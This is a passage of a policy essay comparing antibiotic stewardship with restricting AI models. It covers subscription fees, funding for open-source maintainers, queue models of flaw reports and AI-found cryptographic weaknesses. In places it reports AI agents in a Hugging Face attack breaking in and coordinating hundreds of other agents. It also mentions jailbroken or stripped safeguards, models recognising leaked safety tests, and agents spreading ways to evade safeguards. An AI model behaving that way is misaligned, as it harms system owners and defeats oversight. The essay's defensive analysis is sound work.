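The expansion has been slow. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024) reported that NHS England had opened a new tender that August with a budget of £100 million a year, enough for five to 20 drugs. NHS England expected such a process to take six to eight months, and its tender notice gave a start date of 1 April 2026. According to a government report published on 4 December, the contracts will now start in 2027 (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription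 model to start in 2027*), at least 28 months after the tender opened.

The National Audit Office put the cost of the scheme at £1.9 billion over 16 years, or about £119 million a year, and urged the government to track the results carefully. The main result, whether the fees bring new antibiotics to market, will take much longer to see. Both pilot drugs existed before the scheme began, so buying them cannot show that the scheme encourages development.

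The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) called the model "world-leading" but found very little progress in reducing resistant infections in people. That finding covers the whole national plan, and two drugs for rare infections could hardly have changed the result.

Doctors' own reports suggest that the scheme has had a less welcome effect on their prescribing. *Exploring the views of infection consultants in England* reports a survey of all 753 infection consultants in England's acute hospitals, of whom 235 replied. About 70% of respondents welcomed the model, and 58% thought it would stimulate research. But respondents also reported using more cefiderocol after it began, and 42% would give the new drugs to patients with risk factors for resistance before the laboratory had confirmed the infection.

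A fixed fee may encourage greater use, because an extra course no longer costs the health service anything. Some of the increase may be appropriate, if price had previously kept the drug from patients who needed it. The consultants considered prior approval by infection specialists, stewardship ward rounds and a dedicated pharmacy team among the most effective safeguards. Delinked payment therefore addresses the seller's incentive to sell more, but hospitals still need the same controls on prescribing. *The UK Antimicrobial Registry (UKAR)* describes a register that has been collecting data since May 2023 on patients who receive new antimicrobials. These data should eventually help show whether the extra use was worthwhile.

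### Schemes elsewhere

One country's fee is only part of what a company needs to recover its costs. Sweden guarantees about €400,000 a year for each of five existing antibiotics, mainly to keep them available there. Italy set aside up to €100 million a year from 2025 to negotiate higher prices for new ones. Italy still pays by the course, so a higher price gives the company more reason to sell each extra course, although a national registry monitors use. On 25 November 2026 the European Union adopted a pharmaceutical reform that includes a voluntary subscription model (German Center for Infection Research, *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*, 2026).

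In the United States, the PASTEUR Act would create subscription contracts for new antibiotics, but the bill has stalled. Pharmaceutical Technology described it in 2024 as an earlier-stage project than Sweden's. Existing American incentives are mostly faster review, longer exclusive rights and extra hospital payments.

Funders can also reduce a company's costs before it has anything to sell. CARB-X, a partnership based at Boston University that supports the development of antibacterial products, announced in November that the Novo Nordisk Foundation would give it another $60 million over four years (CARB-X, 2026). A grant keeps a small company working, but once its drug is on sale, the company still earns more by selling more of it.

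### A fixed fee for a restricted AI model

AI companies, like antibiotic makers, lose income when they restrict a product, because they mostly charge by the amount of use or the number of subscribers. But they don't have the antibiotic makers' difficulty in funding new products, since general sales already pay for building new models. Nobody appears to have proposed delinked payment for AI, so the following design is extrapolated from the British scheme.

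A government would pay a developer a fixed sum to keep a model restricted and available to verified defenders. The developer would have to provide emergency access within hours and could not base its sales staff's pay on how much the model was used. A panel would score the model on the flaws its users repaired, since paying for flaws found would reward companies for adding to maintainers' backlogs.

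In the earlier example of two competing developers, the leader earned 1 by releasing its model. Waiting three months, until its rival caught up, would have saved it only 0.5 of harm. A fee slightly above 0.5 would persuade it to wait and would spare everyone else harm of 4.5. But the fee would cover only those three months, after which the rival would need to be paid too.

Governments are the natural funders, because people who would never contribute also benefit. They could share the cost in proportion to the size of their economies and ask banks and cloud-computing companies, which have much to lose from attacks, to contribute. A country that refused to pay would be just as safe as one that paid, so each would be tempted to let others pay.

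Speed would be a greater difficulty. The advantage from a restricted release probably lasts little more than a year at most, so a tender as slow as Britain's would finish too late. Governments would have to agree terms before any particular model existed, and the contract would have to end automatically once independent testers found an equally capable model on open sale.

A fee that rose with the danger of the model would also reward companies for building dangerous models and offering to withhold them. Even a well-designed fee would make extra scans free to approved users, who might then scan more, just as consultants reported using more cefiderocol. The contract would need to cap the number of unchecked reports those users send to volunteers.

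The case for paying is weaker for AI models than for antibiotics. Britain's fee is meant to encourage the development of drugs that might otherwise not exist, while a fee for restraint would briefly delay the release of a model that already exists. Whether the delay is worth the fee depends on how many flaws people can repair in that time.

### Paying maintainers

Demand on the people who do the repairs has grown quickly. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, rose from about nine to about 70 a month. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, says that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, was working so much that his wife raised it with him for the first time.

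Industry responded with at least five initiatives between May and July 2026. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, backed by $5 billion. Chainguard followed with Athena, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, and a finance-industry forum formed an alliance called OSERA. Nvidia then introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance. Also in July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a programme to receive reports of flaws and coordinate their repair. All are too new to have much of a record.

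The money may not reach the volunteers with the longest queues. Red Hat says Lightwell is meant to serve its business customers, so software that few of them use may get little from it. Alpha-Omega pays for security work on open-source projects and has made more than 70 grants since 2022. In May, Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process reports.

Two days after the PHP patches came out, Quintin (2026) called for more support for open-source software in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Quintin pointed out that PHP, the language behind most websites, depends on a few volunteers, and argued that corporations should contribute both money and people. PHP's history supports the request for people in particular, since the stalled repair was finished only after several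 people worked on it full time. But the team's way of making decisions had also delayed the repair, and money alone would not have changed that.

Delinked payment suits maintainers better than it suits AI models. A bounty pays finders by volume, and curl's bounty brought in many false reports. A salary pays a maintainer to be available, much as Britain's fee pays for a drug to be kept available. The funding also needs to last, because if a one-year grant ends while reports are still arriving faster than volunteers can handle them, the backlog starts growing again. British antibiotic contracts can run for up to 15 years.

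### Repairs written by AI

Anthropic's code-scanning tool also proposes fixes. Companies used it to patch 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, roughly 30 times the rate at which maintainers later patched the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic did not state how many flaws the tool had found in all, so the companies may have patched only the easy ones. They also had the advantage of fixing their own code.

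A company can test and install a fix to its own code without asking anyone, but an outsider who writes a fix for an open-source program has to convince a maintainer, who will be responsible for it long afterwards. Athena's patches, for example, protect users only once projects release them and people install the new versions.

Writing the fix may also be a small part of the work. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week on reports and each takes ten hours on average, including two to write the fix. If AI did all the writing, the team could handle 6.25 reports a week instead of five. If eight arrived each week, the wait would still pass 90 days, but in the 46th week instead of the 22nd. To keep up, the team would have to cut the average to 6.25 hours per report, which means saving time on checking too.

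Once a fix is released, users still have to install it. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. The most common reason for postponing fixes was fear of breaking something (28%), ahead of lack of time (22%). AI tools that test an update against a company's own systems might therefore help more than tools that write further patches.

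Staff also matter. Of the teams with a dedicated security group or role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts immediately, compared with 23% of the others. Organisations that can afford such a role may be better run in other ways, so the gap probably overstates the role's effect.

### More capacity or fewer reports

In the queue model, the backlog grows by *r* − *m* a week, where *r* is the number of reports that arrive and *m* is the number that maintainers can handle. Policy can reduce *r* or raise *m*. The project that handles five reports a week and has received eight a week, half of them false, for 22 weeks has a backlog of 66. Each of the following policies would clear it in another 66 weeks.

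| Policy | Arriving each week | Handled each week | Wait for a new report at the start | Real flaws confirmed over 66 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve all reports at random | 4 | 5 | 13 weeks | 165 |
| Stop only the false reports | 4 | 5 | 13 weeks | 297 |
| Add capacity | 8 | 9 | 7 weeks | 297 |

A blunt limit leaves 132 real flaws unreported, and an attacker may still find them. A perfect filter confirms as many flaws as the extra capacity does with five-ninths of the work, but finders wait nearly twice as long at first. No filter is perfect, so policy should combine filtering with extra capacity. If the submission form proposed earlier cut arrivals from eight to 5.6 reports a week, maintainers would need capacity for only 0.6 more reports a week, instead of three, to stop the backlog growing.

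If each report takes ten hours and a full-time engineer costs $200,000 a year, handling three more reports a week would cost about $150,000 a year per project, and handling 0.6 more would cost $30,000. For 1,000 projects, the totals are $150 million and $30 million a year. The larger total is 3% of Lightwell's $5 billion, so money is probably not the main obstacle. It will be harder to find engineers who know the code and whom its maintainers trust. Poireault quotes Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, on banks that can now find flaws with AI but are "not equipped to fix" them.

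Some engineers doubt that any affordable capacity will be enough. Gaynor's *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* warns that teams trying to restore the old balance by repairing flaws one by one will crowd out other work. Engineers could instead write less vulnerable code, for example by removing features nobody uses or choosing a programming language that rules out common memory errors. That reduces *r* without hiding flaws, because there are fewer to report.

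Stenberg expects the surge to slow as maintainers fix old flaws, in which case a few years of extra capacity might be enough. In the OpenSSF survey, however, 58% of respondents said they were shipping code faster than security review could keep up, and 60% said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their software. If these changes add new flaws fast enough to keep the surge going, the extra capacity will have to be permanent.

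## Where the comparison with antibiotics fails

Paying people to repair software would make sense even if AI had nothing in common with antibiotics. The case for restriction, feedback and limits on use depends more on the comparison. The differences between AI and antibiotics weaken some of these measures and strengthen others.

### Attackers plan ahead

Unlike bacteria, human attackers can wait until a hospital's defences are weak. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists the freedom to choose a target, a moment and a goal among attackers' advantages. A hospital that treats 95% of its infections correctly has done well, but a company that patches 95% of its 200 servers is still vulnerable, because an attacker can scan for the other ten.

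Attackers' ability to plan also limits what is safe to publish. Hospitals can publish resistance rates without helping bacteria, but a public list of the software projects with the longest repair queues would show attackers where to look. Whoever collects the surveillance indicators proposed earlier should therefore publish totals and give project names only to people who can help. Requiring written justification also works less well than it does in hospitals, because an attacker can invent a good reason.

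On the other hand, the threat of prison can deter human attackers but not bacteria. Lohn lists attackers' lack of legitimacy and the risk of escalation among defenders' advantages. Restricted release benefits from deterrence, because a company that has verified its users and kept logs can help the police identify an attacker.

Chassang applies the point about planning to AI agents and suggests comparing them with insurgents, small groups who hide in a much larger population. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent decided to build a way to delegate work, then directed hundreds of others along several lines of attack. Counterinsurgency researchers stress that the surrounding population knows things an army cannot see. People share more of what they know when someone gives them security and useful services.

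Chassang would therefore train agents to recognise misbehaviour in other agents, keep the evidence and report it clearly. During the attack, one agent noted that others were breaking in, called this clearly unethical and declined to join. Under Chassang's proposal, it would also have reported them.

Such reports could overwhelm the people who read them. If agents checked a million interactions a day and wrongly reported one in a thousand, staff would receive 1,000 false alarms a day. An agent could also make false reports about other agents that obstruct its plans. These reports need the same triage as flaw reports.

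### A search can lead to a repair

An antibiotic taken for a cold does not help the patient and may promote resistance. Using AI to search a program for flaws can lead to a repair that permanently removes a flaw for everyone, so the value of the search depends on what people do with the result.

Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of finding and using a flaw over the next year if no defender looks for it. If a defender finds it and the maintainers repair it in time, the chance falls to 5%, which allows for leaks. If the defender publishes it before the maintainers repair it, the chance rises to 60%. Searching reduces the overall risk only if the maintainers repair more than (60 − 20)/(60 − 5), or about 73%, of the flaws that defenders find in time.

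If finders kept unrepaired flaws secret, the chance of an attack on each one might be 25% instead of 60%. Searching would then be worthwhile if maintainers repaired more than a quarter of the flaws. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why limiting searches is a poor approach here. Paying for repairs and publishing flaws more carefully both make the same searches safer.

The 90-day convention complicates this because it exists to stop software makers from ignoring reports. One compromise would be to extend the deadline for volunteer projects with long queues and keep it for companies that can afford to hire staff.

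Too little searching for vulnerabilities by defenders is also harmful. People who don't get the antibiotics they need suffer most of the harm themselves, though they may infect others, whereas leaving a widely used program unsearched puts all its users at risk. *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to prepare for patches that will address decades of technical debt (work that developers have put off). A stewardship programme that counted fewer searches as success would delay this work. The programme should also list the important software that no defender has searched with a strong model in the past year.

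Lohn reviewed nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI might change each. Lohn concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer. That is a good reason to limit particular uses of AI instead of AI use in general.

### Encryption can fail without widespread use

In the threshold model of resistance, how quickly a drug loses its effectiveness depends on the share of people who take it, but encryption can fail as soon as one person learns how to defeat it.

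When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key using a method that relies on a very hard mathematical problem. An attacker could break RSA, one of the common methods, by finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a public number. If one group finds a fast way to do this, restraint by everyone else does not restore the protection.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

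Both companies had planned to move their own systems to newer, post-quantum encryption standards several years from now. They now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. These standards are meant to resist quantum computers, which could break today's common encryption methods if anyone built a large enough one. The standards use different mathematics and, according to the companies, do not share the newly found weaknesses.

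A hospital holds back a reserve antibiotic to keep it usable, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI held back their methods to give people time to stop using the old cryptography. Secrecy could not fix the weakness in the mathematics, so the delay helps only those who switch before it ends.

The length of the delay depends on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies made it independently, which suggests that others could. Suppose three other organisations each have a 20% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them has succeeded is about two-thirds by the middle of 2027, but only about 7% by the end of 2030. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) gives the end of 2030 as Britain's deadline for moving its highest-priority systems.

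The real odds may be better. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's cyber agency, did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and the agency kept its timetable. He also said the deadlines were not optional.

Some of the damage may already be irreversible. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years and an attack becomes practical at the end of 2034. Records sent since the end of 2024 would still be sensitive. Someone who had stored the hospital's traffic could read six years of sensitive records if it switched to post-quantum encryption at the end of 2030, or two and a half years' worth if it switched in mid-2027.

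Secrecy also made it harder for defenders to plan. Neither the companies nor the US government named the affected algorithms or said whether the findings break or only weaken them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common family of methods.

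A hospital that knows which drug is failing can replace only that drug, but operators who do not know which algorithm is weak have to plan to replace all the likely candidates. Those who know of the weakness may be right to keep it secret, but surveillance then gives everyone else much less guidance.

Switching to post-quantum encryption is easy for some users. Whitehouse said it already protected about 70% of Britain's internet traffic, and that people with reputable services and automatic updates would get it without doing anything. Switching is harder for organisations with old equipment that nobody can update. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a security executive's warning that critical infrastructure and organisations short of money or staff would struggle most.

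Researchers are also using AI to test the replacement standards. On 30 November Anthropic published separate findings that weaken the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) states that the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size. Otto reports that Anthropic saw no practical threat but had become somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. Publishing this research while withholding the other findings is sensible if nobody can use the published attack yet.

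According to Otto, the NSA's advisory treats the ability to replace an algorithm as equal in importance to the algorithm's strength. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also makes this ability part of moving to the new standards. The medical equivalent would be a steady supply of new antibiotics and a fast way to get them to hospitals. Cryptography has an advantage because anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. Most of the cost of replacing one comes from finding and updating the devices that use it.

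Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. She argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay within national borders or a handful of AI companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument fits how cryptographers work. They trust a method because many capable people have tried and failed to break it. If using AI for such attempts were banned, people would be trusting methods that had faced weaker tests.

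Anthropic and OpenAI intend to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This restriction may delay attackers, but it could also shut out independent researchers unless the companies offer them verified access. It must be paired with replacement cryptography and a deadline for completing the switch. Asking ordinary users to use AI less would not help.

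### Files that nobody can recall, and a few suppliers

A government ban on a farm drug takes effect as farmers run out of stock, but an open-weight model never runs out. Its users need no prescriber, and its developer cannot recall copies they have downloaded. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from such models. Closed models are safer, but users have tricked them into ignoring their safeguards, and thieves could steal the model files.

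Restriction therefore has to come before release. After release, the measures that still work are those applied where the output arrives, such as checks on flaw reports, and those that strengthen the target. Lohn distinguishes three situations: developers control access to a capability, control it only partly, or can no longer control it because models have spread. A capability may pass through all three as other developers catch up. Restricted release suits full control, while verified access and monitoring still help under partial control. Repair is useful throughout and becomes the main defence once models have spread.

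The strongest AI models are easier to control than generic antibiotics, which many firms sell and people in some countries can buy without a prescription. In December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A government can negotiate a waiting period or a fixed-fee contract with three companies far more easily than it can supervise thousands of pharmacies.

Concentration can also speed up repairs. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, backed a faster move to the new standards. Such companies can upgrade millions of people's connections without asking each person to act, whereas a stewardship programme has to persuade doctors one at a time.

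In exchange for this convenience, governments depend on a few companies for information about what their models can do. Concentration could also weaken one of Chassang's proposals, that agents refuse to trade with those that behave badly. Chassang says this cannot work if production becomes heavily concentrated, because agents would have too little need to deal with one another.

### Trials and guidelines that arrive too late

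Meeker's trial of written justification and peer comparison lasted 18 months. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5.2 seven months later. If new models kept arriving at that pace, users in an 18-month trial would change models twice before it ended.

Rules that name particular models will soon be out of date, but a rule based on an outcome, such as the share of a sender's reports that maintainers confirm, can outlast several models. It also helps to agree in advance how to respond to surveillance results, because then nobody has to write a new guideline each time the numbers change. Researchers could run repeated eight-week trials with whatever models people are using, though these would miss slow harms such as lost skill.

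Some uses of AI change more slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that adoption lags decades behind innovation in fields where mistakes endanger people, partly because nobody can anticipate every condition a complex model will operate under. It gives the example of a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Hospitals usually have time for a proper trial, and this tool needed one. Guidelines and slow audits therefore suit clinical AI better than they suit the search for software flaws.

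Another difficulty is that people have not agreed on what counts as appropriate AI use. Meeker's team could count inappropriate prescriptions because doctors agree that antibiotics do not help a cold. There is no equivalent rule for when someone may use AI to search another person's code. A maintainer, a student and a thief can all make the same request. As *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out, it is hard to restrict harmful abilities without also affecting beneficial ones.

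Audit and peer comparison will be weak until people agree on what counts as good use. It would be easier to start with how people report what they find, as the form proposed earlier does. A reporting standard would improve reports, but it would not catch thieves, because they do not submit reports.

### Other models that policy could borrow

A congestion charge is a better model for an overloaded service than antibiotic stewardship. Cities such as London and Stockholm charge drivers to enter the centre because each car slows the others down. In the queue model, with random arrivals and widely varying handling times, an extra report adds a total of *r*/(*m* − *r*)² weeks to the other reports' waits. For a project that can handle five reports a week, the total is about a day and a half when two arrive each week, four weeks when four arrive, and 490 weeks when 4.9 arrive. A fair charge would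 be close to zero for a quiet project and very high for one near its limit.

Maintainers can use a refundable deposit to discourage bad reports without charging for good ones. Suppose a sender pays $50 and gets it back if the maintainers confirm the flaw. Suppose also that the sender values the credit for a confirmed flaw at $200. A sender who is right 10% of the time expects to gain $20 and lose $45 per report on average, so will not send one. A sender who is right half the time expects to gain $100 and lose $25. The deposit discourages anyone who expects to be right less than 20% of the time.

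There is no standard for judging why somebody ran a search, and a deposit does not require one. But it would exclude people who cannot spare the money and some well-founded but unproven suspicions. A third party should hold the deposits, because maintainers who could keep them would have a reason to reject true reports.

The idea of a refuge comes from pest control. American regulators have required farmers who plant maize or cotton engineered to make its own insecticide to grow some ordinary plants as a refuge. Insects without resistance survive on the ordinary plants and mate with the few resistant survivors from the engineered crop. If the resistance gene works only when an insect inherits it from both parents, most of the offspring can't survive on the engineered crop.

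If 1% of the copies of the gene in an insect population are resistant, only one insect in 10,000 has the two resistant copies needed to survive on the engineered crop. If the whole area grows that crop, every survivor is resistant, and so are all its offspring. If 10% of the area is a refuge planted with the ordinary crop and insects mate at random, the resistant share of copies rises only from 1% to about 1.09% in a generation.

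The equivalent of a refuge in a population of AI agents would be to keep starting a fixed share of new agents with their original principles, so that selfish agents could not take over completely. Nobody appears to have tested this. In the Hugging Face attack, a newly arrived agent accepted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how evaluators would score their task, which suggests that new agents might adopt selfish principles instead of diluting them. Refuges would not help against human attackers, who remember a method even if other people don't know it.

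Vaccination prevents infections instead of preserving the drugs that treat them. It can also protect people who have not had the vaccine. If each case of a disease would infect four others, a vaccine that protects 75% of people cuts this to one, and protecting more people makes the disease die out. Installing patches early works the same way against a worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines.

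Many attackers scan the internet directly for vulnerable machines, so a vulnerable machine gains little from its neighbours' patches. It may still benefit if enough machines are patched to make the attack unprofitable. Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 to build and earns $500 per victim. The attacker needs more than 200 victims to make a profit, which is possible with 1,000 vulnerable machines but not with 150. Preventing attacks does not require AI users to hold back, but somebody has to know about the flaw first or write the software without it.

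Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, which they call the most neglected part. Resilience includes limiting the damage when a defence fails and recovering quickly, for example with tested backups or the ability to change encryption methods. It does not depend on knowing who has a model or on the developer being able to recall it. Resilience is a better guide than stewardship for open-weight models and encryption.

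Kapoor and colleagues argue for resilience, but they also expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society, which weakens their case. Slow change gives people time to adapt to new jobs and services, but it also means hospitals and water companies will take time to become resilient. A small group of attackers may not face the same delay, and Lohn lists defenders' greater bureaucracy among attackers' advantages. A restricted release could give these organisations some of the time they need, so restriction and resilience work well together.

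Resilience is also harder when there is no quick substitute for what is lost. A bank can restore its files from a backup, but a profession that stops training beginners may need decades to rebuild its supply of experts. Preserving what exists matters more in such cases, though the right way to do so may be through practice rather than by restricting AI use.

### Matching the instrument to the margin

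The main considerations are why the margin shrinks, whether anyone still controls the use, and whether a replacement is available.

| Shared margin | Why it shrinks | Instruments that suit it | What would do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working antibiotics | Use favours resistant microbes | Restriction, review of prescriptions, vaccination | Limiting one drug without watching its substitutes |
| Maintainers' time | Reports arrive faster than people can handle them | Checks before submission, refundable deposits, paid maintainers | Restricting a single model |
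| The head start on attackers | Attackers gain access to strong models | Restricted release for a limited time, with faster repair and installation | A general limit on defenders' searches |
| Encryption | Someone discovers a mathematical weakness | Replacement, with the methods kept secret in the meantime | Asking ordinary users to use AI less |
| Doctors' unaided skill | Lack of practice | Regular work without AI, with feedback on the results | Saving the best doctors for emergencies |
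| A profession's supply of experts | Employers train fewer beginners | Support for training posts, surveillance of recruitment | Waiting for a visible shortage |
| Writing as proof of effort | Readers can no longer infer effort from good writing | Interviews and paid trial tasks | Voluntary restraint that readers cannot see |
| Private safety tests | Questions leak and models learn to recognise tests | Rationed access, reserved questions, regular replacement, comparison with real use | Withdrawing a leaked question for a while |
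| Control of AI agents | Methods of evading safeguards spread between agents | Strong containment, reports from other agents, monitoring models held in reserve | Repeated exposure to weak safeguards |
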